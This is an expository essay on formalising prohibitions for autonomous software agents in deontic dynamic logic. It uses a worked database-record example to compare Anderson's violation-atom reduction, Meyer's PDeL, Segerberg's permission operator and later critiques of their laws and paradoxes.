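# Specifying norms for autonomous agents in deontic modal logic: from a designer's prohibition to a formula over actions and violation atoms

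## States, actions and the violation atom

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Computer scientists developed dynamic logic in the 1970s to reason about how a program changes the state of a machine. Since the late 1980s researchers have combined the two to state norms for autonomous agents, which are programs that choose their own actions. The designer of such an agent writes each rule as a formula. A prohibition's formula means that in any state where a certain condition holds, every way of doing a certain action leads to a state that counts as a violation. Because the formula has an exact meaning, a program can test it against a model of what the agent can do.

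An agent looks after one customer record in a company's database, and its designer wants it to obey the rule "do not delete a record that has no backup". To turn that rule into a formula, the designer first needs a formal description of the database and the agent's actions, and then a way to mark a situation as a breach.

### States and transitions

The description starts from atoms, which are simple statements that are either true or false. Two atoms are enough for the database. The atom r means "the record exists" and b means "a backup of the record exists". A state specifies which atoms are true and which are false at one moment, so two atoms allow four states. A transition is one step from a state to the same or a different state, labelled with the name of the agent's action. This agent can back up the record, delete it, restore it from the backup, re-enter it by hand, or wait.

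| State | r | b | Transitions from this state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | true | false | back_up to s2; delete to s4; wait to s1 |
| s2 | true | true | delete to s3; wait to s2 |
| s3 | false | true | restore to s2; wait to s3 |
| s4 | false | false | re_enter to s1; wait to s4 |

If a row does not list an action, the agent cannot perform it in that state. In s3 there is no record to delete, and in s4 there is no backup to restore from.

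Logicians call such a structure a labelled transition system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic* defines it as a non-empty set of states, a set of pairs of states for each action name, and a set of states for each atom. In the database model, r is the set {s1, s2}, and delete is the set {(s1, s4), (s2, s3)}. The model does not include how long a deletion takes or why the agent would want one.

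Dynamic logic adds two operators that describe the results of actions. The box formula [α]φ is true in a state when every way of doing α from there ends in a state where φ is true. The diamond formula ⟨α⟩φ is true when at least one way of doing α ends in a state where φ is true. Each can be defined from the other, since ⟨α⟩φ is equivalent to ¬[α]¬φ. Some way of doing α leads to φ exactly when not every way leads to ¬φ.

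In state s2, for example, [delete]b and ⟨delete⟩b are both true, because the only delete transition from s2 goes to s3, where the backup still exists. If deleting the record sometimes wiped the backup as well, s2 would also have a delete transition to s4, where b is false. Then ⟨delete⟩b would still be true in s2, but [delete]b would be false.

Box and diamond formulas also differ where the action is impossible. A box formula is a claim about all the outcomes of an action, so if there are no outcomes, nothing can make it false and it is vacuously true. A diamond formula needs at least one outcome, so it is false. In s3, where the agent cannot delete anything, [delete]r is true and ⟨delete⟩r is false. The box formula is true in such a state even if the formula inside it is a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic logic gives a model with a state where "after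 either action, a contradiction is true" holds because no action is possible there.

Actions can be compound. The expression α;β means doing α and then β, and [α;β]φ is equivalent to [α][β]φ. The expression α∪β means doing one or the other, and [α∪β]φ is equivalent to [α]φ ∧ [β]φ, because a choice guarantees a result only if both options do. Sequences can express why the designer cares about backups. The formula ⟨delete;restore⟩r is true in s2, where the agent can delete the record and then restore it. It is false in s1, because deletion leads from there to s4, where restoring is impossible.

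This machinery comes from the verification of computer programs. In 1969 Tony Hoare introduced a notation for claims of the form "if A is true beforehand, then B is true whenever program α finishes". At the suggestion of some of his students, Vaughan Pratt recast Hoare's system as a modal logic, a logic of necessity and possibility, and published it in 1976. In that form Hoare's claim becomes A → [α]B. In 1979 Michael Fischer and Richard Ladner published the simpler propositional version, which has atoms instead of numerical variables. The labels need not name programs. Van Eijck and Stokhof describe dynamic logic as a tool box for analysing many kinds of action, including communication.

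### From standard deontic logic to Anderson's reduction

So far the model describes what the agent can do but not what it should do. For that the designer has to borrow from philosophy. Fourteenth-century logicians noticed that "obligatory" and "permitted" behave much like "necessary" and "possible", as Hilpinen and McNamara recount in *Deontic Logic* (2012). Georg Henrik von Wright's *Deontic Logic* (1951) developed the comparison using symbolic logic, and the modern subject dates from then. Its best-known system, standard deontic logic, has an operator O that applies to a proposition, so that Op means "it is obligatory that p". The other notions are defined from O, with p forbidden when O¬p is true and permitted when O¬p is false. The two main axioms are that O(p → q) and Op together imply Oq, and that Op excludes O¬p, so obligations never conflict. A further rule makes every logical truth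 obligatory. Few logicians defend this as a claim about duty, but it keeps the mathematics simple. On the usual account, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), each possible world has at least one world that is acceptable from its standpoint, and Op is true at a world when p is true in all the worlds acceptable from it. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues, in *Deontic Logic* (2013), call the name "standard deontic logic" a misnomer, since the field no longer treats the system as its standard.

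In 1958 the American philosopher Alan Ross Anderson proposed that logicians could do without a separate notion of obligation. Take ordinary modal logic, where □ means "necessarily" and ◇ means "possibly", and add one special proposition, V. In the description that John-Jules Meyer gives in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, a retrospective from 2019, V indicates a "bad" state of affairs, or the violation of some set of rules. Then define:

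Op = □(¬p → V)

A proposition p is obligatory when □(¬p → V) is true, meaning that its failure necessarily implies the bad state of affairs, V. It is forbidden when □(p → V) is true. It is permitted when it is not forbidden, which is equivalent to ◇(p ∧ ¬V), meaning that p can be true without a violation.

Anderson needed only one assumption about V, that it is avoidable (◇¬V). The principles of standard deontic logic then follow by ordinary modal reasoning. One is the axiom that obligations never conflict. If p and ¬p were both obligatory, then both ¬p and p would imply V in every possible state. Since one of them is true in each state, V would be true everywhere, which contradicts the assumption. The principle that "ought" implies "can" follows similarly. By assumption, V is false in some possible state. If p is obligatory, p must be true in that state, because ¬p would imply V, and therefore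 p is possible.

Anderson's reduction does not quite match standard deontic logic. Hilpinen and McNamara point out that Anderson had in mind the usual sense of necessity, on which whatever is necessary is also true. With that assumption, the reduction yields one extra principle, O(Op → p), or roughly "it ought to be that obligations are fulfilled". If the reduction's arrow is the ordinary conditional of textbook logic, every necessary truth is also obligatory, simply because there is no possible state where it fails. Lokhorst (2008), in *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems*, sets out the version that Anderson preferred by 1967, which uses relevant implication, a stricter conditional whose first part must have some bearing on its second.

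The Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger independently arrived at a definition equivalent to Anderson's, using a constant for "what morality prescribes" where Anderson used one for the bad outcome. Leibniz had come close in the seventeenth century, defining the obligatory as what is necessary for a good person to do.

It is hard to say what V stands for. Anderson first read it as a sanction, or as liability to one, but it is doubtful that a duty exists only where a penalty does. If V instead means that someone has violated a norm, the definition of obligation looks circular, because the notion of a violation already contains obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontic logic treats this as an open philosophical problem, but one that leaves the reduction formally useful. The circularity does little harm in designing an agent, because the designer is not trying to discover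 what obligation is. The designer treats V as another atom in the model and decides which states carry it.

In the database model, V is true in s4, where the customer's data are gone altogether, and false in the other three states. If "necessarily" means "in every state of the model", Anderson's definition makes O(r ∨ b) true, because s4 is the only state with neither record nor backup, and V is true there. This means that the customer's data ought to exist somewhere. O(r) is false, because in s3 the record is missing and there is no violation.

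### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

The obligation O(r ∨ b) is close to the designer's rule but not the same, because it concerns the state of the database and mentions no action. Removing every transition from the model would not change its truth value. A disk failure that destroys the only copy of a record violates the obligation just as a deletion would, even though the agent has deleted nothing. Choosing a different proposition does not help. To forbid that the record be missing, the designer would have to put V in s3 as well, and an agent that backed up the record before deleting it would then count as a violator.

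People say that Jimmy must tie his shoelaces, not that it is obligatory that Jimmy's shoelaces are tied, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a parent ties them, the proposition that they are tied is true, but Jimmy still has not done what was asked. Meyer complains that the early literature blurs the distinction between acts and propositions by applying "ought" to propositions and then illustrating the result with acts. This is a little unfair to von Wright, whose 1951 system used letters to stand for types of act. According to Hilpinen and McNamara, Arthur Prior's 1955 textbook apparently began the shift to propositions, which made deontic logic look like the rest of modal logic and simplified the mathematics.

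One repair keeps the propositions and adds an operator for agency, "Jane brings it about that". Let p be "the candle is lit". "Jane ought not to bring it about that p" requires only that Jane not light the candle. "Jane ought to bring it about that not-p" requires her to make sure the candle is not lit, perhaps by locking it away so that nobody else can light it either. Standard deontic logic lacks this operator and can express both only as O¬p, the candle ought not to be lit.

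Philosophers dispute whether "Jane ought to do A" means the same as "it ought to be that Jane does A". John Horty gave a counterexample in 2001. An agent with $5 can keep it or gamble it, ending up with either $10 or nothing. If more money is better, the best possible world is one where the agent gambles and wins. On the usual account of O, which defines what ought to be in terms of the best worlds, it therefore ought to be that the agent gambles. Yet nobody would conclude that the agent ought to gamble, since choosing to gamble does not guarantee winning. Critics have replied that the argument depends on this account of O, and that similar puzzles arise where no one is acting. The example still matters to a designer, because an agent controls which action it takes but often does not control the outcome.

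Broersen and colleagues single out two prominent ways of representing action in deontic logic. In stit logic (from "sees to it that"), an action has no name and is identified by who performs it and what it achieves. In dynamic logic, actions have names in the language, as "delete" does in the designer's sentence. Meyer used dynamic logic in 1988, adding Anderson's V to it and defining an action as forbidden when every way of doing it ends in a state where V is true.

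### The designer's rule in the model

Anderson's □ covers every possible state. The box of dynamic logic is narrower, since [delete] covers only the states that a deletion from the present state can produce. With it the designer can write "do not delete a record that has no backup" as:

(r ∧ ¬b) → [delete]V

If the record exists and has no backup, then every way of deleting it ends in a violation. The formula has the same form as Hoare's claims about programs, in which a condition beforehand guarantees a result afterwards, except that here the result is one to avoid. A person or a program can check the formula by going through the states one by one.

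| Formula | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [delete]V | true | false | true | true |
| ⟨delete⟩V | true | false | false | false |
| ⟨delete⟩¬V | false | true | false | false |
| (r ∧ ¬b) → [delete]V | true | true | true | true |

The only delete transition from s1 goes to s4, where V is true, so [delete]V and ⟨delete⟩V are both true in s1. The only delete transition from s2 goes to s3, where V is false. The agent can therefore delete the record in s2 without a violation, so [delete]V is false there and ⟨delete⟩¬V is true. In s3 and s4 deletion is impossible, so [delete]V is vacuously true, and ⟨delete⟩V and ⟨delete⟩¬V are both false.

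The last row is the rule. Its condition, r ∧ ¬b, is true only in s1, where [delete]V is also true. In the other states the condition is false, which makes the conditional true whatever comes after the arrow. The rule therefore holds throughout the model.

The rule holds because the designer put V in s4. Conversely, given that deleting leads from s1 to s4, any model that satisfies the rule must have V in s4. The rule does not determine where V is false. A model with V in all four states would also satisfy it, and ruling that model out requires Anderson's assumption that V is avoidable. Leaving s2 and s3 unmarked is a separate decision by the designer.

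An agent in s1 that has to delete the record can still do so without ending in a violation state. The formula ⟨back_up;delete⟩¬V is true in s1 because backing up leads to s2, deleting from there leads to s3, and V is false in s3. If the agent deletes first, it lands in s4, where ⟨re_enter⟩¬V is true, so it can leave the violation state by re-entering the data by hand.

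## Defining "forbidden" as "every way of doing it ends in violation"

The designer's rule for the database agent has [delete]V after its arrow. Meyer (1988), in *A different approach to deontic logic*, made formulas of this shape the definition of a prohibition, in a system with the name PDeL:

Fα = [α]V

An action α is forbidden when every way of doing it ends in a violation. The designer's rule then becomes (r ∧ ¬b) → F(delete).

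F(delete) is true in s1, where the record has no backup, and false in s2, where it has one. The designer does not have to list the forbidden actions for each state, because anyone can calculate them from the model's transitions and marks for V. The calculation also covers combinations of actions that the designer never considered.

### Actions and assertions

PDeL keeps two kinds of expression strictly apart. Assertions are true or false in a state, as r, V and [delete]b are. Action expressions stand for things an agent can do, and they are neither true nor false. The designer can build complex actions from simple ones in five ways:

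| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α;β | do α and then β |
| α∪β | do α or do β |
| α&β | do α and β at the same time |
| if φ then α else β | do α if φ is true now, otherwise do β |
| not-α | do something other than α |

The last of these is hard to define exactly, and PDeL's account of obligation depends on it. The operator F takes an action and yields an assertion, so F(delete) can appear in an assertion such as b → ¬F(delete), but not where an action is required.

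Representing joint actions requires allowing more than one action name per transition. In PDeL an agent acts in steps, and each step is a non-empty set of simple actions performed together. The name "delete" covers every course of action whose first step includes deleting, whatever else the agent does in that step or later. Logicians call this the open reading of actions. The expression α∪β covers the courses of action that belong to α or to β, and α&β covers those that belong to both.

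These courses never end, so the definition of F must also specify when V has to be true. Meyer uses the end of the shortest opening stretch that makes the course count as doing α no matter what follows. That stretch is one step for "delete" and two for "back_up;delete". The action α is forbidden if V is true at the end of this stretch in every course that does α.

### Laws for compound actions

The table applies the definition to several compound actions that the agent might start in s1.

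| Action | Where it can end | Forbidden in s1? |
|---|---|---|
| wait;delete | s4 | yes |
| back_up;delete | s3 | no |
| delete;wait | s4 | yes |
| delete;re_enter | s1 | no |
| delete ∪ back_up | s4 or s2 | no |
| delete ∪ (wait;delete) | s4 | yes |
| if b then delete else (back_up;delete) | s3 | no |

For sequences the law is F(α;β) ↔ [α]Fβ. F(α;β) abbreviates [α;β]V, which is equivalent in dynamic logic to [α][β]V, and [β]V is Fβ. A sequence is therefore forbidden exactly when doing its first part always leads to a state where its second part is forbidden. Waiting and then deleting is forbidden in s1 because the agent is still in s1 after waiting. Backing up and then deleting is not forbidden, because the backup takes the agent to s2, where deletion is not forbidden. Only the end state counts, so the row for delete;re_enter shows the sequence as not forbidden even though it begins with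 a forbidden deletion. Later critics attacked this feature.

The law for choices is F(α∪β) ↔ Fα ∧ Fβ, because [α∪β]V is equivalent to [α]V ∧ [β]V. This fits ordinary usage in that a sign forbidding eating or drinking forbids both. But it also means that a choice is not forbidden if at least one option can be done without a violation, which can be surprising. In s1, "delete or back up" is not forbidden, although an agent that chooses to delete ends in a violation.

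This law has exceptions in PDeL because of when the system checks V. "Delete or do something other than delete" covers every course of action, so the shortest stretch that qualifies has no steps, and the choice is forbidden only if V is already true. Suppose nothing is wrong yet, but deleting and not deleting would both lead to a violation. Each option is then forbidden, but the choice between them is not. Meyer illustrates the same failure with a clock. The time will be one unit later whether or not the agent does α, but it is not one unit later now.

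A conditional action is forbidden if the branch that applies in the present state is forbidden. In symbols, F(if φ then α else β) is equivalent to (φ → Fα) ∧ (¬φ → Fβ). An agent can follow the instruction in the last row of the table without a violation in both s1 and s2, because it makes any missing backup before it deletes.

For joint actions, the law holds in only one direction: Fα ∨ Fβ → F(α&β). Every way of doing both actions is also a way of doing α, so if every way of doing α ends in a violation, every way of doing both does too. The converse fails because two actions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the agent could also erase the backup. In s2, deleting the record leaves the backup, and erasing the backup leaves the record, so neither is forbidden. Doing both at once leads to s4, so the joint action is forbidden.

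The law for joint actions also requires α and β to last equally long. Suppose the agent can notify the customer while it deletes the record, and that notifying changes neither r nor b. If the agent performs delete & (notify;re_enter) in s1, it first deletes and notifies, which leads to s4, and then re-enters the data, which leads back to s1. F(delete) is true in s1 because V is true after one step, but F(delete & (notify;re_enter)) is false there because the joint action takes two steps and V is false by then. This cannot happen when the actions have equal duration.

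### Does one violation make everything forbidden?

If α is forbidden, one might expect α followed by anything else to be forbidden too. The table has a counterexample, since F(delete) is true in s1 and F(delete;re_enter) is false. Yet Anglberger, in *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics*, lists an equally strong formula as a theorem of PDeL:

Fα → [α]Fβ

It means that after a forbidden action, every action is forbidden. An agent that wrongly deleted a record would be forbidden to re-enter it.

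The formula seems to follow from the open reading, in which "delete" covers every course that begins with a deletion, including those that continue with a re-entry. So "delete" and "delete, or delete and then re-enter" cover the same courses. If one expression may replace the other inside F, the law for choices gives F(delete) → F(delete;re_enter), and the law for sequences turns that into F(delete) → [delete]F(re_enter).

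Anglberger adds that the result becomes absurd if whatever is obligatory must also be permitted. After a forbidden action, both β and not-β would be forbidden, so β would be obligatory but not permitted. No state can be like that, so no state can follow a forbidden action, and therefore no action that anyone can perform is forbidden.

Meyer replied in 2019 that this describes a simplified system, not PDeL. A deletion takes one step, and a deletion followed by a re-entry takes two. A violation present after the first step may be gone after the second, so two expressions that cover the same courses are not always interchangeable inside a formula about V. The reply is sound, and the database model supports it, since deletion is forbidden in s1 and the later re-entry is not. But this precision means that PDeL lacks some of the most familiar laws of dynamic logic. Meyer also concedes that PDeL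 is so intricate that later work has often restricted its language, for instance by allowing not-α only when α is a simple action.

### Theorems that can no longer be written down

Separating actions from assertions removes several problematic theorems of Anderson's system. One was O(Op → p), "it ought to be that obligations are fulfilled". In PDeL, O must apply to an action, and Op → p is an assertion, so the formula is ungrammatical rather than false. FFα, "it is forbidden that α is forbidden", is ungrammatical for the same reason. The principle that every logical truth is obligatory also goes, because a logical truth such as "the record exists or it does not" is not an action.

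Anglberger singles out another principle of Anderson's system: if p necessarily implies q and p ought to be the case, then q ought to be the case. This leads to the Good Samaritan paradox. Suppose a traveller ought to help a man who has been robbed. If the traveller helps a robbed man, then a man has been robbed, so by the principle it ought to be the case that a man has been robbed. The argument cannot reach this conclusion in PDeL, because "a man has been robbed" describes a situation, and O cannot apply to situations.

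PDeL also changes where V is evaluated. Anderson's definition is a conditional from p to V, with both evaluated in the same possible state, whereas PDeL evaluates V in the state the action leads to. Being in a violation state therefore does not by itself make any action forbidden. In s4, V is true, but F(re_enter) is false because re-entering the data leads to s1.

This leaves the designer with no PDeL formula for a sensible requirement on a situation, such as "The customer's data ought to exist somewhere." In 1996 d'Altan, Meyer and Wieringa combined PDeL with Anderson's operator so that a designer could state rules about both situations and actions. As Meyer recalls, they argued that requirements on situations do not reduce to requirements on actions.

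The grammar also doesn't prevent every paradox, although Anglberger quotes Meyer's 1993 claim that the move to dynamic logic disposes of "most (if not all) of the nasty paradoxes" of deontic logic. A paradoxical argument that mentions only actions can often be rebuilt in PDeL's own symbols. The law for joint actions is an example.

### The penitent's paradox

If doing α is forbidden, then by that law doing α while making amends is also forbidden. In s1, F(delete) implies F(delete & notify), so an agent that may not delete the record also may not delete it while telling the customer. Logicians call this the penitent's paradox because the conclusion sounds like a ban on repentance.

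Much of the oddity comes from the English sentence "It is forbidden to delete while notifying", which suggests that the notifying is wrong. The formula means only that every way of doing both ends in a violation. It does not imply F(notify), which is false in s1 because notifying the customer without deleting anything leaves the agent in s1. A prohibition also has to cover combinations to be useful. If F(delete) applied only to deleting on its own, an agent could get round it by sending a message at the same time.

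The law does not apply to amends that really repair the damage. If they come afterwards, the action is a sequence, and F(delete;re_enter) is false in s1. Suppose instead that the agent could back up the record in the same step that deletes it, going straight from s1 to s3. Then one way of deleting would avoid a violation, so the law's premise, F(delete), would be false in s1, and so would the rule (r ∧ ¬b) → F(delete). The designer of such an agent would have to forbid the narrower action of deleting without backing up in the same step.

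A single violation atom still cannot express that deleting the record and telling the customer is surely better than deleting it in silence. In 1987, when working on the Good Samaritan, Meyer introduced several violation atoms for different degrees of seriousness. Anglberger orders them so that a violation of one degree includes every lower degree, much as three days in prison include two. V≥1 stands for a violation of any degree and V≥2 for a serious one. If silent deletion ends in V≥2 and deletion with notice only in V≥1, then every deletion is forbidden to the first degree, and silent deletion is also forbidden to the second. The penitent's inference still holds at each degree, but the degrees now distinguish the two kinds of deletion.

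Anglberger also uses the degrees to question Meyer's definition itself. A pilot whose plane is going down can crash-land, which may save some of the passengers, or do nothing, in which case everyone dies. Both end badly, so on Meyer's definition both are forbidden, yet nobody would blame the pilot for the crash-landing. Anglberger therefore proposes that α is forbidden when three conditions are met:

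- α may end in a violation.
- It is possible to refrain from α.
- For some degree of violation, every way of doing α reaches it and some way of refraining does not.

Under the new definition, doing nothing is forbidden but crash-landing is not. Anglberger leaves open whether the definition has paradoxes of its own. It keeps the penitent's inference whenever the joint action is possible. Every way of doing α&β is a way of doing α, so it is at least as bad as the definition requires, and refraining from α is one way of refraining from α&β. The drawback for a designer is that telling whether an action is forbidden also requires examining the alternatives.

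### What V stands for

All these calculations assume that the states where V holds are already marked. The meaning of V affects which states the designer should mark, and even which laws hold. Smiley reports in *Relative necessity* that Anderson originally used an unspecified penalty to define a forbidden action as "one whose commission entails the application of the sanction". Taken literally, this makes V true in the states where someone is actually punished.

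The obvious objection is that offenders often escape punishment. Suppose a regulator fines the company for a lost record only if the customer complains. Deleting the record in s1 then leads to a fine only sometimes. Since F requires every outcome to be a violation, deletion would not be forbidden if a violation meant a fine. This reading can also forbid too much. If the regulator were about to fine the company whatever the agent did, even waiting would always end in a fine and so would be forbidden.

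A defender of the penalty reading can take V to mean that a fine is due, whether or not anyone collects it. An undetected deletion then still ends in V, which answers the objection about escape. But some rules have no penalty, and a company's internal rule about backups may well be one of them. Also, a fine is due when someone ought to pay it or is entitled to demand it, and that is the kind of notion the definition was supposed to explain.

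Royakkers (1998), in *Dynamic deontic logic*, drops the penalty from the meaning of V. V then means that "the situation is in contravention of the law", whether or not a sanction follows. This reading suits a designer best, because it covers rules with and without penalties and does not depend on anyone being caught. But it brings back the objection that the definition is circular, since a breach seems to be whatever results from doing something forbidden.

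On this reading, the definition is circular as an account of what "forbidden" means. Lokhorst (2006) found a formal counterpart of this problem in the version of Anderson's system that uses relevant implication. In that system the special constant defines O, but the constant can also be defined from O if the logic allows quantification over propositions. Neither notion is more basic than the other, so the reduction cannot show that duty is really something else.

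The calculation, however, is not circular. In the database model, the designer can specify where V holds with the formula ¬r ∧ ¬b, which mentions no norms. F(delete) then follows from that formula and the transitions, so no one needs to know beforehand what is forbidden. The normative judgment lies in the designer's choice of ¬r ∧ ¬b, which cannot be derived from any logic.

Even when read as "breach", V could describe either the present or the past. Royakkers writes both that V indicates that a forbidden action took place and that it means the situation contravenes the law. These readings give different results after a repair. Once the agent has deleted the record and re-entered it by hand, the database is in order again, but the agent has still broken the rule. V then becomes false if it describes the present situation. If it records the past, it must stay true forever, so the model needs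 a second copy of s1 for agents that have already broken the rule.

If V never becomes false again once it is true, every state after a violation satisfies [β]V for any action β. Then Fα implies F(α;β), and Anglberger's disputed formula, on which everything is forbidden after one violation, is true in the model. A designer who wants the agent to be able to recover from a violation should let V describe only the current state and keep any record of past violations in a separate atom.

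### Segerberg's satisfactory states

Eight years before PDeL the logician Krister Segerberg, in *Applying Modal Logic*, had sketched a similar reduction that starts from permission. The paper introduced philosophers to dynamic logic, partly by way of the programs on a family washing machine, and the reduction is one of two brief examples near its end. In place of V it has an atom OK, which is true when the world is "deontically satisfactory":

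Pα = [α]OK

Segerberg defines an action as permitted when every way of doing it ends in a satisfactory state. In Segerberg's example, a father allows his child, Kim, to go to the beach or to the movies. If permission applies to propositions, as in standard deontic logic, it follows only that at least one of the two is permitted, but not which one. Segerberg's definition makes P(beach ∪ movies) equivalent to P(beach) ∧ P(movies), by the same law for choices that Meyer's system uses, so Kim may pick either.

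If OK is the opposite of V, Meyer's and Segerberg's definitions can be compared case by case. Meyer counts an action as permitted when it is not forbidden.

| Outcomes of α | Meyer | Segerberg |
|---|---|---|
| all satisfactory | permitted | permitted |
| all violations | forbidden | not permitted |
| some of each | permitted | not permitted |
| none, because α is impossible | forbidden | permitted |

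The definitions give the same result when an action has exactly one outcome, as each simple action in the database model does wherever the agent can perform it. They can differ when only some of an action's possible outcomes are violations. If deleting the record in s2 sometimes wiped the backup as well, Meyer's definition would not forbid the deletion, because it could still end without a violation, but Segerberg's would not permit it.

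A designer who worries about such accidents can define "forbidden" as "not permitted" in Segerberg's sense. This amounts to ⟨α⟩V, which says that at least one way of doing α ends in a violation. Anglberger names this as the other obvious way to reduce prohibition to dynamic logic. A choice is now forbidden if either option is, so "delete or back up" becomes forbidden in s1. The penitent's inference is no longer valid, because a way of doing α that ends in a violation need not be a way of doing α together with β. If the agent can back up and delete in one step, deleting is forbidden in s1 but deleting while backing up is not. That is close to what the designer meant, though, awkwardly, an agent can do something forbidden by doing something permitted.

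Segerberg warned that the definition works only where no obligation has already been violated, and the same limit applies to Meyer's. An agent that waits in s4 stays in s4, where V is true, so waiting is forbidden under both definitions, even if the agent did not cause the data loss and waiting makes nothing worse.

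## Conditions on a prohibition and conditions for acting

The condition in the designer's rule, r ∧ ¬b, combines two unrelated conditions. The designer's reason for the prohibition is ¬b, "there is no backup", so ¬b is a norm precondition, the condition under which a rule applies. The other condition, r, "the record exists", has no bearing on what the agent should do. The agent cannot delete a record that does not exist, so r is an executability precondition, the condition under which an agent can perform an action.

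Dynamic logic can express executability without a new symbol. Since "true" holds in every state, the formula ⟨delete⟩true means only that deletion is possible. In the database model it has the same truth value as r in every state. The designer can record that fact separately, as r ↔ ⟨delete⟩true, and shorten the norm:

¬b → [delete]V

The designer requires this formula to be valid in the model, meaning true in every state. If it only had to be true in the agent's current state, the agent's next action could lead to a state where the formula is false.

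| Formula | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬b | true | false | false | true |
| ⟨delete⟩true | true | true | false | false |
| [delete]V, which is F(delete) | true | false | true | true |
| [delete]¬V | false | true | true | true |
| ¬b → [delete]V | true | true | true | true |

Dropping r makes no difference in this model, because where r is false the agent cannot delete anything and [delete]V is vacuously true. It matters when the software changes. Suppose a new version lets the agent delete half-entered records, which do not yet count as existing. Only the shorter rule covers these records, because r is false for them. With that rule, the designer has to correct only the statement about when deletion is possible.

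### Forbidden because impossible

F(delete) is vacuously true in s3, even though a backup exists there and the rule does not apply. The formula [delete]¬V, which is Segerberg's strong kind of permission with ¬V in place of OK, is also vacuously true there. Deletion is therefore both forbidden and strongly permitted in s3, as it is in s4.

[delete]V and [delete]¬V can both be true, but only when deleting is impossible, because together they are equivalent to [delete]false. The same oddity arises without a violation atom. Segerberg's later deontic action logic, DAL, instead sorts outcomes directly into permitted ones, forbidden ones and possibly some that are neither. An action is forbidden if all its outcomes are forbidden, and permitted if all its outcomes are permitted. The axioms for DAL in *Deontic Action Logics* (Areces, Cassano and colleagues, 2025) include one by which an action is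 both permitted and forbidden exactly when it is impossible.

In *To Do Something Else*, Ju and van Eijck changed Meyer's definition so that an action is forbidden if every way of doing it passes through a bad state, even if it ends in a good one. The definition still concerns every way of doing the action, and there is no way of doing the impossible action, 0, so F0 (0 is forbidden) is true in every state.

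This does not affect an agent that only avoids forbidden actions, since it could not have deleted the record anyway. But compound actions can also be vacuously forbidden. In s2, where deletion is harmless, F(delete;delete) is true because the first deletion takes the agent to s3, where it cannot delete again. An operator who asked why deleting twice was forbidden would find no norm that explains it.

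Vacuous truth can also hide a mistake in the model. If the designer forgets to enter the delete transitions, [delete]V is true in all four states and the rule passes its test, as would any other prohibition on deleting. The designer should therefore also check that ¬b ∧ ⟨delete⟩true is true in at least one state. In the database model it is true in s1, so the rule forbids something the agent could do.

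### Requiring that the action be possible

The obvious repair is to add executability to the definition. Writing F′ for the new notion:

F′α = ⟨α⟩true ∧ [α]V

F′(delete) is true in s1 and false in the other three states, which matches what most people would say. Anglberger's definition has the same effect because its first condition requires that the action can end in a violation, and an impossible action cannot.

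F′ is useful for identifying which actions are forbidden in a given state, but it does not improve the statement of the norm. The formula ¬b → F′(delete) is false in s4, where there is no backup and nothing to delete. To fix this, the designer has to restore the executability precondition and write (¬b ∧ ⟨delete⟩true) → F′(delete). This is equivalent to the old ¬b → F(delete), because both formulas are true where deletion is impossible.

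It also changes the relation between prohibition and permission. If "permitted" still means "not forbidden", every impossible action becomes permitted. The designer can avoid this by keeping Meyer's ⟨α⟩¬V as a separate definition of permission. An impossible action is then neither forbidden nor permitted, so the absence of one status no longer implies the other.

The laws for compound actions become more complicated. The table leaves aside the exceptions that come from PDeL's timing of V.

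| Action | F is true when | F′ is true when |
|---|---|---|
| α;β | [α]Fβ | ⟨α⟩F′β ∧ [α]Fβ |
| α∪β | Fα ∧ Fβ | Fα ∧ Fβ ∧ (F′α ∨ F′β) |
| α&β | Fα ∨ Fβ (sufficient only) | (F′α ∨ F′β) ∧ ⟨α&β⟩true (sufficient only) |
| if φ then α else β | (φ → Fα) ∧ (¬φ → Fβ) | (φ → F′α) ∧ (¬φ → F′β) |

Only the law for conditional actions keeps its form. The law for sequences, F′(α;β) ↔ [α]F′β, fails in both directions. The right-to-left direction fails in s1 because the agent cannot restore anything there, so [restore]F′(delete) is vacuously true, but F′(restore;delete) is false because the sequence is impossible. The left-to-right direction fails if another program may delete the record while the agent waits in s1, so that waiting can lead to s1 or s4. F′(wait;delete) is then true, because the agent can wait and then delete, and doing so always ends in a violation. But [wait]F′(delete) is false, because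 in s4 there is nothing left to delete.

The law for choices fails in one direction. In s1, "delete or restore" is forbidden in the new sense because deleting is the agent's only option and it is forbidden. But restoring is not forbidden in that sense, because it is impossible. A prohibition on an action also no longer extends automatically to every joint action that includes it. In s1, F′(delete) is true, but F′(delete & back_up) is false if the agent cannot do both in one step.

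The new laws for sequences and choices also need the old F, so a designer who adopts F′ has to keep both. It is simpler to define F as Meyer did and check separately whether ⟨α⟩true holds.

### A condition on the rule or on the action

The formula ¬b → F(delete) is a conditional prohibition, with the norm precondition ¬b outside F. The designer might instead write F(if ¬b then delete), which prohibits a conditional action. The two sound alike in English, but whether they are equivalent depends on what the agent does when ¬b is false.

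Conditional actions in PDeL normally have an "else" part, which determines what is done when the condition is false. When there is none, Meyer's 1988 system allows three readings of "if φ then α" in a state where φ is false. The action may fail, meaning that it cannot be performed. It may be idling, which leaves the state unchanged. Or it may be anything at all. The law for conditional actions gives a formula for each reading. The table evaluates these formulas for the instruction "if there is a backup, delete the record", taking "anything" to mean any single step.

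| When φ is false | F(if φ then α) | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fail | φ → Fα | true | false | true | true |
| idle | (φ → Fα) ∧ (¬φ → V) | false | false | true | true |
| anything | (φ → Fα) ∧ (¬φ → [any]V) | false | false | true | false |

In s1 there is no backup. If the instruction fails there, it counts as forbidden only because the agent cannot carry it out. If the agent idles instead, it stays in s1, where V is false, so the instruction is not forbidden. In s4, idling leaves the agent in a violation state, but an agent that may do anything can re-enter the data and reach s1. In s3, all three formulas are true because there is a backup but no record to delete.

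PDeL's timing complicates the last reading. If "anything" covers every possible course of action, [any]V reduces to V, as in Meyer's clock example, and the reading gives the same formula as idling. To get the values in the table, the designer has to limit "anything" to one step.

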